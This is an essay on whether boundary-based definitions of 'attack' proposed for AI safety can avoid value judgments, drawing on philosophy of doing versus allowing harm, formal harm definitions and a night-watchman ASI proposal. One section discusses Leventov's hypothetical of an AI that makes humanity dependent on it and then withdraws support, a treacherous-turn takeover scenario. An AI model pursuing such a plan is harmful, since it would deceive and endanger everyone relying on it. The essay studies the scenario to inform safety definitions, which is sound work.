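A baker who loses her customers can usually still buy food and medicine. But suppose a man is dying of an infection, and the only chemist in town refuses to let him have the cure. Nothing of hers enters his body, so under the crossing definition she hasn't attacked him. When a reader put a case like this to Dalrymple in the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he answered "Definitely not", because "Omission of beneficial actions is not a counterfactual impact." His prediction-error test compares what follows an act with what would have happened without it, and the chemist has done nothing that we could remove for the comparison.

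Withholding a life-saving drug does not seem to be an attack, however badly we think of the person who withholds it. Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) describes doctors who are about to give one patient a massive dose of a scarce drug when five others arrive, each needing a fifth of that dose. If withholding the drug were an attack, the doctors would attack somebody whichever patients they treated.

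Withholding can also be as wicked as an attack without being one. James Rachels imagined a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath, and another who goes in to drown his cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Only the first man attacks his cousin, but Rachels thought the second man's behaviour no better. Frances Kamm disagrees, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. She holds that we could permissibly kill the first man, but not the second, if doing so would bring his cousin back to life.

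Another reader asked Dalrymple whether he was sure about the cure even if the disease was about to cross the man's boundary and the cure would prevent it. The chemist still isn't an attacker, because the germs cross the boundary and she doesn't. But an instruction to defend people's boundaries would give a machine a reason to hand over the cure, which a rule against crossing them would not.

### When the supplies stop

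Leventov gave a harder case in a comment on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. An AI system automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. He wrote that this would respect people's boundaries and still be "an evil treacherous turn". By Dalrymple's reasoning about the cure, the system has only stopped helping. But if it waited on purpose, it has killed people as surely as a poisoner would, and the definition does not cover an attack on all of humanity.

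Lakin tentatively replied that breaking a promise can violate a boundary. In Lakin's account, when Alice promises Bob something, she gives him a piece of herself, and he plans his future around it. If she takes it back on terms they never agreed to, she steals from him. On this view, an AI system that agreed to support people and then broke the agreement would be stealing from them.

This extends Bob's boundary too far, to whatever others have promised him. A friend who promises to help him move house and then stays in bed has also taken something back, but she hasn't attacked him. Agreements can also have gaps. A contract to run the power stations may not specify how much notice the system must give before stopping, and people who have read the whole contract may disagree about how much notice the system owes them.

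The reply fails altogether if nobody promised anything. The system might have supplied cheaper bread and electricity each year until the last farmer and the last engineer retired. People would still have planned their lives around it, so we could try replacing the promise with their reliance. An example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, described in Fiona Woollard's survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, counts against this. A helpful man usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. The neighbour relied on him, but the man attacked nobody. If we count only *reasonable* reliance, we have to judge what the neighbour could fairly expect.

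Perhaps the cases differ because the AI system made people dependent on it, whereas the man didn't make his neighbour old. Whether somebody caused dependence is a factual question. But a supermarket that puts every grocer in a valley out of business, and later closes because it is losing money, has also caused dependence without attacking anyone.

A better repair would count a withdrawal as an attack if the agent made people dependent in order to harm them by withdrawing. This test would count the collapse as an attack if an AI system had planned it, but wouldn't count the cases of the helpful man and the supermarket. It depends only on the agent's plans. It wouldn't cover a withdrawal by a system that had run the economy reliably for fifty years before its goals changed.

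Another possible test is whether the withdrawal returns people to an old danger or exposes them to a new one. In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu imagine a machine that gives a dying patient a drug to which his body thoroughly adapts. If the doctors switch it off, he dies of a kind of shock, not of his disease. They call this killing because the withdrawal creates a new cause of death. Similarly, people who had fed themselves before the AI system arrived would starve because it stopped. This comparison requires a baseline, the state of affairs against which we judge whether an act has made someone worse off.

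### Worse off than what?

Suppose a family's dry fields yield 10 sacks of grain a year. An engineer moves into the valley and waters the fields from her own pump, charging nothing and promising nothing, and the yield rises to 30 sacks. After five years she switches the pump off, and the yield falls back to 10. If the baseline is what would have happened had she left the pump running, the family loses

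30 − 10 = 20 sacks a year

and she has harmed them. If the baseline is what they would have had without her, they lose

10 − 10 = 0

and she hasn't. Both calculations are correct, and no further fact about the valley determines which one to use.

Now suppose the family let their old rainwater ditches collapse while the pump was running, so that without the pump the fields yield only 4 sacks.

| Baseline | Yield under the baseline | Yearly loss when she switches the pump off |
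|---|---|---|
| She leaves the pump running | 30 sacks | 26 sacks |
| She never came to the valley | 10 sacks | 6 sacks |
| She dies the night before, and the pump stops without her | 4 sacks | 0 sacks |

Because the family has become dependent on the pump, switching it off now harms them even compared with the engineer never having entered the valley. For the same reason, Leventov's case involves a harm under the second baseline, since people could feed themselves before the AI system arrived, but not under the third. The result also depends on the period considered. The engineer gave the family 100 extra sacks over five years, and if they now lose 6 sacks a year, it would take nearly 17 years for the loss to cancel that gain.

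Philosophers have found counterexamples to both ways of imagining the agent absent. Shelly Kagan describes a king's younger son who squanders his inheritance and starves when his elder brother, the new king, refuses him food. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and eaten well. By that baseline, the new king harmed his brother, although he only refused to help him. Kagan also imagines a king who stabs his wife in the leg while saving her from choking. The stabbing harms her even though she is better off than she would have been without him.

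Asking what would have happened if the agent had been absent doesn't work either. In Frances Howard-Snyder's example, Franz, an SS officer, tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz's absence would have made no difference to the victim, yet Franz killed him.

Taken literally, Dalrymple's test has this problem too. Without Franz's act, the closed model's predictions would have been just as wrong, so by this test Franz pierced nothing. We can fix this without a value judgment by tracing the injuries to the person who actually inflicted them. In the pump case, though, the engineer inflicts no injury, and we can say what she did to the family only by choosing a baseline.

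### Burning the food, sealing the house

Burning all the food within a man's reach is more than withholding help, yet on Dalrymple's view it almost surely pierces no boundary. Dalrymple didn't explain why, but a model of a person with an intact boundary presumably includes what happens to people who stop eating, so his starvation would fit the model's predictions.

To close this gap, he wanted to add goals such as providing food. A machine with that goal would have to feed a starving man whether an arsonist or a drought had left him hungry. But when there isn't enough food for everyone, somebody must still decide how the machine should share it, just as Foot's doctors must decide who gets the drug.

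Dalrymple's answer changed to "Probably" when the reader asked about enclosing a house in concrete with somebody inside. In his model, typical people have a substantial ability to walk to nearby streets. Once concrete blocks the door, a woman who tries to walk out stays where she is, so the model predicts her position wrongly.

The strict crossing definition does not count this obvious attack, because the concrete affects the woman's inside only through what she sees and feels of it, and blocks the effects of her actions. Dalrymple's test classifies it as an attack because his model includes her ability to move about.

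But typical people can also get a meal by walking to a kitchen or a shop. If the model included that ability, it would mispredict the man whose food had burned, just as it mispredicts the woman in the sealed house. Typical shopkeepers can also find customers for their bread, so if we include every ability that is common enough, the new baker across the street may count as an attacker. To include only the abilities that matter most, we have to judge which those are. Lakin's answer about the concrete was also conditional. He thought it probably pierced the membrane, depending on how far out membranes extend and "how much of the law is included".

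Dalrymple's exception for people who are already walled in causes a further problem. Suppose two gangs want to shut a man in for life, and the second pours its concrete an hour after the first has finished. By Dalrymple's test, only the first gang crosses the man's boundary. If the first gang later breaks up its own wall, the second gang's concrete still keeps the man inside.

### Who owns the net?

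Foot distinguished two ways of allowing something to happen. One is forbearing to prevent it, as when somebody leaves a dripping tap running. The other is removing an obstacle that was holding it back, as when somebody pulls out a plug. Doing harm means starting a harmful sequence or, as she later added, keeping one going when it would otherwise have ended. On her account, withholding the cure is forbearance. But burning the food might count as removing an obstacle to starvation, in which case the arsonist would only have allowed the man to starve.

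Jeff McMahan tried to correct this kind of result in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993). In his example, a person jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter has put a net below to catch him. In one version, the jumper's enemy takes the net away. In another, the firefighter moves it to catch two other people. The jumper dies either way, but McMahan holds that the enemy does harm and the firefighter merely allows it. He proposes that someone who removes a barrier merely allows harm if he provided the barrier himself and it either isn't working yet or needs more from him to keep working.

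These conditions may not be purely factual. Persson and Savulescu point out that McMahan can treat a barrier as needing more from its provider even when he has nothing left to do, because it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider". A hospital ventilator that runs by itself can therefore count as continuing aid. They take "properly belong" to mean that the provider may rightfully use the resources, and suspect that McMahan classified these withdrawals as letting die because he thought them permissible. McMahan himself had warned that the intuitions the distinction supports might not be "so well grounded as one could wish".

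Woollard openly relies on ownership. She imagines a man who needs a net to save his wife, Violet, from another burning building. If he takes his own net from under the jumper, he merely allows the jumper to die. If he takes a net that belongs to the jumper, he does harm, although his movements and motives are the same. She told Richard Marshall in an interview that cancelling a regular payment to charity also merely allows harm, because the money belongs to the person who cancels it. Woollard argues in *If This Is My Body* that the distinction between doing and allowing harm protects what belongs to people from intrusion by others, and that without this protection nothing would truly belong to anyone, not even their own body.

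On Woollard's view, burning a man's grain does him harm, while a farmer who burns his own grain, which a hungry man had hoped to buy, merely allows the man to starve. Anyone can apply this distinction once they know who owns what, but ownership can be unclear. If a town bought the firefighter's net with a tax that the jumper had paid for thirty years, people who agreed about every payment could still disagree about whether the net was partly his. If the law decided the question, changing property law would change which acts are attacks.

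Some philosophers avoid relying on ownership. Persson and Savulescu, for example, say that you let something happen only if it would have happened had you made no decision. On this account, taking away the net causes the jumper's death whoever owns it. In an example of McMahan's, an accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away a tenth of a man's income to save the lives of people in a remote village, and the man telephones to stop the payment. On the same account, he causes the villagers' deaths. Persson and Savulescu can accept this because they don't think killing is in itself harder to justify than letting die. Someone defining attack can't dismiss the example so easily, because a definition based on causing death would make the man an attacker.

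Jonathan Bennett instead counts the ways someone could have behaved. Roughly, he thinks a person brings about a result if most of those ways would not have led to it. An AI system that must do thousands of precise things to keep an economy running therefore only allows the collapse when it stops, since almost anything else it might do would also let the economy fail. But Quinn imagines a man, Henry, in a room where any movement will set off a bomb and kill somebody. If Henry waves his arm, he kills that person. Yet by Bennett's test he only allows the death, because nearly everything else he could have done would also have set off the bomb.

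### The starving child

Rothbard accepts the consequences of a rule that forbids only aggression. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, reprinted by Mises Daily as *Children and Rights*, he argues that a parent may not murder or mutilate a child but should have "the legal right not to feed the child". He holds that rights forbid interference but never require anyone to help. He treats a parent's moral duty as a separate question.

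His reasons are more careful than the conclusion suggests. He asks why, if a child's helplessness creates an enforceable duty, that duty should fall on the parents rather than someone else. If it falls on them because they created the child, he argues, it should not end when the child grows up. And if sick children have a right to care, the law must specify how far poor parents have to ruin themselves to provide it. He borrows an example from Williamson Evers, in which a stranger pulls a child from a burning wreck that has killed its parents. Hardly anyone thinks the rescuer must then raise the child.

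Zwolinski considers the starving child a fairly devastating objection to the non-aggression principle. He points out in *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle* that the principle would also forbid a neighbour to trespass to give the child bread. The crossing definition handles the case no better, because it counts nobody as an attacker if the boundary is the skin, and only the neighbour if the boundary includes property.

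A defender of the definition could reply that starving a child is terrible neglect but not an attack. McMahan, Persson and Savulescu all think that people who say a mother who starves her baby *killed* it are influenced by her duty to feed it. But Foot notes that morality and law recognize that a man can murder his child by starvation just as he can by poison. A parent and a neighbour may both do nothing to feed the child. If only the parent's inaction is an attack, the difference must lie in what she owes the child.

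In his reply to Zwolinski, Smith tries to derive that duty from the parent's own choice. According to Smith, a guardian can tell others to stay out of an infant's upbringing only because she has accepted the duty to keep the infant alive. She may hand over the role, but she must make a good-faith effort to find someone to take it. He compares her to a pilot who has agreed to carry passengers and may not bail out mid-flight. Leaving the infant to starve would be "willful murder".

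Part of this idea could work without a judgment about duty. We could say that someone attacks a helpless person if she prevents everyone else from feeding him and doesn't feed him herself. This covers a parent who locks the door and an AI system that stops running the farms while keeping people out of them. It doesn't cover a parent who walks away and leaves the door open. Smith's account covers that parent if she had accepted guardianship, but it seems to leave out a mother who gives birth alone and never accepts the role.

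### Land inside other people's land

Libertarians also disagree about owners whose land surrounds somebody else's. The economist Walter Block considers a settler who claims a bagel-shaped ring of unowned land by working it, which keeps everyone else away from the untouched land in the middle. In *Rejoinder to Dominiak on the necessity of easements* (2021), Block calls the ring illegitimate because it gives the settler control of land he never worked. Block concludes that the settler must grant an easement, a right of passage, to anyone who wants to settle the middle. The article also discusses Dominiak's proposal to extend such easements to emergencies and to people who would otherwise be trapped. Block had already called encirclement "entrapment" in *Van Dun on Freedom and Property* (2010).

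The libertarian lawyer Stephan Kinsella rejected Block's rule in a 2007 post for the Mises Institute. He argued that it implies a right to cross anybody's property whenever that is necessary to reach somewhere else. If people can't reach the middle, he wrote, that is "not the fault of those who have this resource surrounded". Kinsella (2025) gave the example of a man who owns an acre in Kansas surrounded by a patchwork of other people's land, and said the law could easily handle such cases.

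If the boundary is the skin, the crossing definition can handle the man in Kansas without any theory of easements. He can walk out across his neighbours' fields, and anyone who tackles him attacks him. But then anyone may walk across anyone else's land. If the boundary includes property, he attacks a neighbour by leaving home. As long as he respects their fences, his neighbours can keep him there until he starves without attacking him. He is as trapped as the woman behind the concrete, although his neighbours have built nothing and may have bought their fields before he arrived.

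An exception for necessity would let a man surrounded by his neighbours' land cross it to get out, but someone would have to decide what counts as necessary. He might already have a route along a riverbed that floods half the year, or through the land of a neighbour who charges a month's wages. He and his neighbours could agree about the floods and the price and still disagree about whether he needs another way out. If he does, they also have to settle whose field he may cross.

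### Blockade in international law

A state can also surround another by blockade. The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression*, annexed to resolution 3314 of December 1974, defines aggression as one state's use of armed force against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN Charter. Article 3 lists acts that qualify, including invasion, bombardment and the "blockade of the ports or coasts" of a state by another state's armed forces.

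A fleet could enforce a blockade from the open sea without sending a sailor or a shell across the border. The crossing definition would not count this as an attack unless a state's boundary extends to its trade, but the resolution lists blockade alongside invasion. A state that merely refuses to sell grain to its neighbour uses no armed force and does nothing on the list. The resolution separates withholding from blockade by the means used, much as Chief Justice Holt distinguished the new school from the guns. Adding armed blockade to the crossing definition would be a reasonable fix, since observers can count warships and the merchant ships they turn back.

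The definition also extends beyond this list. Under article 2, a state's first use of armed force in breach of the Charter is only prima facie evidence of aggression. The Security Council may decide that calling it aggression would not be justified in light of "other relevant circumstances", including that the acts or their consequences are "not of sufficient gravity". Article 4 also lets the Council add acts that aren't on the list. If a navy turned back three ships in one afternoon and then left, two governments could agree on what happened to each ship and still disagree about whether it was grave enough to be aggression, and the resolution sets no numerical threshold to settle this.

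The United Nations' *Definition of Aggression* was hard to agree on. According to a note in the UN's legal library, governments recorded their own interpretations when they adopted it, and the Security Council has rarely if ever used it to determine whether aggression has occurred, though the International Court of Justice has referred to it.

Article 3 mentions only ports and coasts, so it doesn't list closing the roads into a landlocked country. If such a country's neighbours all shut their borders, it is in much the same position as the man in Kansas. Its government may say they are strangling it, and each neighbour may answer that it is only deciding who enters its own territory.

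## Whether any repair avoids value judgments

Most of the repairs so far either move the boundary or add a condition to consent. The commenter under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* who expected every version of the idea to fail objected to moving the boundary because a narrow one misses attacks, while a wide one leaves only implied consent to distinguish attacks from other crossings.

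Examples of both problems are easy to find. A commenter under *Protecting agent boundaries* pointed out that somebody could wipe out humanity by blocking out the sun, without doing anything to people's boundaries. Benjamin Sturgeon suggested a wide membrane that takes in everything a person cares about, but that makes the new baker an attacker. The first commenter's example of a hopelessly wide membrane was an entire US state. Someone with that membrane might be very safe if nobody pierced it, but millions of other people live in the state.

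### A proof or a pattern?

The commenter concluded that no reasonably precise membrane could both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety. As another participant objected, the examples don't prove this for every possible boundary, and boundaries differ in more than width. For instance, Dalrymple's model of a person includes her ability to walk out of her house, but need not include a shopkeeper's ability to find customers. A definition of attack also doesn't have to guarantee safety, since people can be harmed without being attacked, as when a drought starves them.

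The strongest version of the prediction, that no factual definition could be correct, is probably false. If two cases that are alike in every fact always deserve the same verdict, then a long enough list of situations, each marked "attack" or "not an attack", would be a correct definition, and anyone could apply it by looking up the case. But somebody would have to judge every case to write the list, and the boundaries researchers hoped to avoid making those judgments.

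A short clause about drugged consent handles the sedative in the coffee, and one about armed blockade handles the fleet, without anyone having to decide what is fair. The examples therefore support the weaker claim that factual clauses can work for the cases they were written for, but that extending them to similar cases often brings in words such as "reasonable" or "owed".

### Looking only at the boundary

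A participant in the same discussion offered a more mathematical conjecture about conditions on the state of a membrane that don't mention what is inside. The conjecture is that such a condition will very probably be either so weak that an adversary can damage the inside while satisfying it, or so strict that the condition itself does damage. "Damage" here means a move towards a state that the being inside would like less.

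A medical example makes it plausible that no condition based only on the boundary can be right in every case. Suppose two patients ask for an injection of penicillin, and nobody knows that one of them has a severe allergy. Until the needle goes in, everything at the boundary is the same for both, including what they have said, so the condition must allow both injections or forbid both. If it allows them, it fails to protect the allergic patient, and if it forbids them, it denies the other patient her medicine.

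The conjecture that nearly all such conditions are bad goes further. But it is about conditions picked at random, and a low success rate among those doesn't rule out designing a good one. The participant concluded only that researchers must do better than picking simple properties of the membrane at random.

Considering what is inside an agent's boundary doesn't require a value judgment, since an allergy is a medical fact and a preference is a psychological one. But it gives up part of Critch's plan, because he wanted to treat boundaries as more basic than preferences. Preferences also can't identify attacks by themselves. The woman whose bakery failed would have preferred the new baker to stay away, but the new baker didn't attack her by competing.

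### Harm in place of crossing

Another repair drops crossings and counts an act as an attack if it harms an agent without the agent's consent. This requires a definition of harm, and two groups of researchers proposed formal ones in 2022.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start with a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. They add a utility function u, which gives every outcome a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a default utility d, with which they compare the actual outcome. An act x that leads to outcome o harms a person if it meets two conditions:

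H1: u(o) < d

H2: doing x rather than some alternative x′ causes o rather than another outcome o′, and u(o) < u(o′)

One definition of causation lets an observer hold some facts fixed while imagining that an act never happened. This solves the case of Franz, an SS officer who tortured a man to death when his colleague Hans would otherwise have done it. If we hold fixed that Hans did not in fact torture anyone and remove Franz's act, the man survives, so Franz caused his death. This step requires no value judgment.

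The default is harder to settle. In one of the paper's examples, a diner considers tipping his waiter but decides to keep the money. Suppose the waiter's evening has a utility of 0.5 without the tip and 0.6 with it.

| | Where diners nearly always tip | Where nobody expects a tip |
|---|---|---|
| Utility without the tip, u(o) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utility with the tip, u(o′) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Default utility, d | 0.6 | 0.5 |
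| H1: is u(o) below d? | Yes | No |
| H2: did keeping the money cause the worse outcome? | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict | The diner harmed the waiter | He did not |

The diner does the same thing in both places, with the same effect on the waiter, so the verdict differs only because the default does. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing a default and consider this flexibility an advantage. For example, if people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life, the definition can represent this as a disagreement about the default. The choice of utility function can also matter. When a parent refuses a child ice cream, H2 holds if we use the child's utilities but may fail if we use the parent's.

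If we set the default by custom, which anyone can observe, then a restaurant manager who has always stolen the tips does the waiter no harm by stealing tonight's. Setting the default at what the waiter is entitled to avoids this result. Beckers and colleagues appeal to entitlement when they explain why Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping golf clubs he had thought of giving him. The same choice arises with the two bakers. The new baker harms the woman if her default is her old income, but not if it is whatever she can earn in competition with him.

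The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. In another of the paper's examples, a self-driving car hits a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and the impact injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer assumes that drivers need ten seconds to react, and the stationary car was eight seconds away, so its model includes only hitting the fence, with a utility of 0.5 for Bob, and hitting the car, with a utility of 0. If the default is 1, for no injury, the self-driving car harmed Bob. But Beckers and colleagues call an act *strictly* harmful only if the alternative would not have been even worse. Hitting the stationary car would have been worse, so hitting the fence was not strictly harmful.

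Bob says he could have steered round the stationary car if his own car had alerted him. If the model includes this third option, hitting the fence was strictly harmful. Whether Bob could have steered round the car is a factual question. But people might agree that he could have, and that most drivers couldn't, and still disagree about whether the manufacturer was entitled to leave this option out of the model.

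### Duties in the default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead of a default utility. For an act with a known outcome y, they define harm as

harm = Σ P(y\* | what happened) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here y\* stands for each outcome the default action might have produced, and U is the person's utility. The max keeps only the outcomes that would have been better for her.

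They illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, so the proportion who survive is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

Another treatment cures 80 per cent of patients and kills the other 20 per cent. The survival rates are equal, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it. If the default is no treatment, the second treatment's expected harm is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, while the first's is 0. This difference matches doctors' preference for the first treatment, which survival rates alone can't explain.

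Now suppose a patient goes untreated and dies. Let life have a utility of 1 and death 0, and assume that the first treatment would have had a 60 per cent chance of curing him. If the default is to give it, the harm of leaving him untreated is

0.6 × (1 − 0) = 0.6

If the default is to leave the patient untreated, the harm is 0, because he was in fact left untreated. Richens and colleagues use treatment as the default for a doctor whose guidelines require it, and no treatment as the default for a bystander with no duty of care. The patient dies in both cases, so the different verdicts depend on who owed him treatment.

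Richens and colleagues defend this by comparing harm to the effectiveness of a drug. Nobody can say whether a drug is effective without specifying a comparison, such as a placebo or a rival drug. This is a good answer for researchers, who can report several comparisons, but a machine deciding whether to stop somebody must choose one.

The two groups disagree about how to choose the default. Beckers and colleagues object that making the guidelines the default implies that a doctor who follows them does no harm, even if the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues would use no treatment as the default in such a case, because the question is about the harm done by the drug itself. This gives a sensible answer, but they chose the default by interpreting the question, and their formula doesn't select it.

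*Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, extends their definition to amounts of harm. They argue that when an act might harm many people, adding up the individual harms weighted by their probabilities is not always appropriate. We would then have to decide how to weigh a small harm to many against a large harm to a few.

Even a perfect definition of harm would not define attack, as the unwanted saline injection and the panic buying in Bengal showed.

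### Writing out the list

Instead of defining attack in general, one could list the acts that a machine should prevent. Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) gives such a list for an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would keep the peace between states. The name comes from the night-watchman state, the kind of minimal government Nozick defended. Neyman later learned that Dalrymple and the researcher Eric Drexler had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022.

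The night watchman's main job would be to prevent invasions and catastrophes such as the release of an engineered virus. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the system would warn it that the invasion would fail and then, if necessary, destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. Governments would still deal with ordinary crimes such as individual murders. An invasion or a virus crosses a boundary in a fairly plain sense, so both fit the crossing definition, but other items on the list don't.

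Extortion is one counterexample. In Neyman's example, the United States threatens to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Neither the threat nor the drawing crosses anyone's boundary. A reader objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage to change what the other side does. A state that threatens to cancel its own foreign aid also uses leverage. We would have to judge which kinds of leverage are legitimate to forbid the threat to draw Muhammad but allow the threat to cancel aid.

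Neyman would also have the night watchman stop early claims to space. He imagines a treaty in 1700 that gave other powers parts of Canada and gave England the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. He thinks we should consider such a treaty illegitimate today, because those who signed it couldn't speak for later generations and didn't know how much they were giving up. In his view, the night watchman should therefore stop Singapore, for example, from sending probes to colonize a large part of space it had claimed in a similar deal. If nobody lives there, the probes cross no agent's boundary, and the objection to them depends on what present people owe future people.

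Neyman would prefer the system to prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but he accepts that China might join only if the agreement excluded this case. Anyone could apply an exception that named Taiwan, but the system would then tolerate the same kind of landing there that it prevented in Poland, and the reason would be China's bargaining power. Another reader asked what the system should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. The two governments could agree about every officer's movements and still disagree about whether anyone had crossed a border between states.

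A reader raised a further objection about propaganda, imagining the United States or China using a superintelligence to disrupt the other's culture. The night watchman could prevent this, but the reader thought separating legitimate from illegitimate influence would be harder than applying the rest of the list, and feared that a small mistake could have permanent effects. Suppose one state broadcasts accurate news into another that censors its press. The two governments may agree that every word is true and still disagree about whether the broadcast is information or subversion.

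Neyman doesn't claim his list is free of value judgments. He expects the major powers to bargain over the details, and suggests resolving unclear cases by simulating a panel of people or by working out a fair bargain in proportion to each power's strength. Either procedure might produce an answer the system could apply. But a bargain in proportion to strength would give little weight to the people of Taiwan, and people would disagree about whether that is fair.

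### Convention and catastrophe

Critch could reply that agents will settle on suitable rules without anyone listing them. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he suggests that respect for boundaries may be a "Schelling" concept, meaning one that different parties settle on because it stands out to all of them. Two people who lose each other at a station might both go to the main clock for the same reason. He points to the Belmont Report, American guidance on research with human subjects, as a sign that a powerful institution can adopt respect for people's autonomy.

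If the conjecture is right, an observer could discover the convention and apply it without judging whether it was good, but deciding to adopt it would still require a value judgment. In the 1880s, for example, European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa without giving the people who lived there a say. Anyone who thinks a convention should have protected those people needs a reason besides the fact that powerful agents converged on it. The Belmont Report also supplements autonomy with two other basic principles, beneficence and justice.

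Dalrymple replies differently because he needs a rule that averts catastrophe, not a complete definition of attack. According to the explanation of his plan in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, such a rule doesn't have to include much ethics. His short list of positive goals includes food, clean water and hospitable atmospheric conditions, the last of which would probably rule out blocking the sun.

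This reply greatly reduces the value judgment but doesn't eliminate it. People who disagree about tattooists and barbers can agree that humanity should survive, and many of the hard cases in this debate don't threaten its survival. Dalrymple also doesn't present his aims as neutral. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he says he wants to formalize injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation, categories he borrows from the moral philosopher Garrett Cullity.

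Leventov doubts that any finite set of rules would ensure humanity's survival, though he doesn't prove this. Even the rules in a short list could conflict. If the only way to bring water to a dry city is across land whose owners refuse access, the machine must either cross a boundary (if boundaries include land) or let people go thirsty. Somebody has to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

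### Law and social roles

In a comment under *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Miyazono suggested that some boundaries have no single natural location and that people have to choose them. Property lines and the powers of towns, for instance, vary with culture and local law. He thought developers could build systems to match the boundaries the law already protects, which would make the systems easier to introduce. He also suspected that natural boundaries might be enough if the only aim was to preserve life.

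Following the law leaves the value judgment to legislatures and courts, which have the advantage of procedures for settling disputes and correcting mistakes. But a machine would still need a way to apply legal standards such as "reasonable", and it would also enforce unjust laws. If a government passed a law confiscating the homes of a minority, the machine would defend the new owners. Miyazono also asked when a fetus or a baby gets its own boundary. A legal system can set a date, but dates may differ between countries, and a machine that worked in two countries with different dates would have to follow each country's rule or choose between them.

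In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, instead of trying to satisfy people's preferences. They also argue that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree to those standards. Their proposal offers another way to handle the counterexamples to the crossing definition, though they don't discuss that definition.

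Roles explain several of the verdicts in this debate. A surgeon may cut a patient when a stranger may not, and a doctor's duty to treat differs from a bystander's. An observer can often look up what a role requires, but some roles are wicked. Beating prisoners may be part of a guard's job, and doing that job well doesn't excuse him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can exclude this role because the prisoners would never agree to it. Their proposal therefore leaves the judgment to the people who negotiate, and somebody must first decide who they are. Small children and people not yet born can't negotiate, so others would have to represent them.

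### Is "attack" partly a moral word?

Some philosophers would say that the trouble lies in the concept of attack itself. They call concepts such as cruelty and courage *thick*, a term that Bernard Williams made familiar in the 1980s. Calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it. On one view, the description and the evaluation can't be separated. John McDowell argued that someone who didn't understand the evaluative concern behind such a word might be unable to apply it to new cases, even after seeing many examples. Others, such as R. M. Hare, thought that the two could be separated, so that "cruel" might mean "deliberately causes suffering", with disapproval added.

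Some evidence suggests that "attack" is a thick concept. Someone who knew only the physical effects of spit and exhaust would struggle to predict that spitting on a man is an attack and driving past him isn't. They would do better if they understood what people mind about being spat on.

But what people mind is also a fact about them. A weed is roughly a plant growing where the gardener doesn't want it. No botanical property distinguishes weeds from other plants, yet a botanist can identify the weeds in a garden by asking its owner which plants she doesn't want, whether or not he agrees with her. If attacks were like weeds, they could look very different from one another and still have a factual definition.

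People also use "attack" without condemning anything. Historians who admire the Normandy landings of 1944 still call them an attack, but it would be strange to praise the landings as cruel or treacherous. "Aggression" seems closer to "cruel" and "treacherous", since people who think a war was justified usually deny that it was aggression. A defender of the crossing definition can therefore accept that aggression is a moral concept and still hope that attack is not.

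It is reasonable to hope that a repaired definition can avoid value judgments in the clearest cases. If a stranger punches a man on a bus, we can tell that it is an attack without any theory of rights. A parent who walks away from her baby and leaves the door open is a harder case. Two people may agree about everything she did and intended and still disagree about whether she attacked the baby, and a more precise description of the baby's boundary won't settle it.
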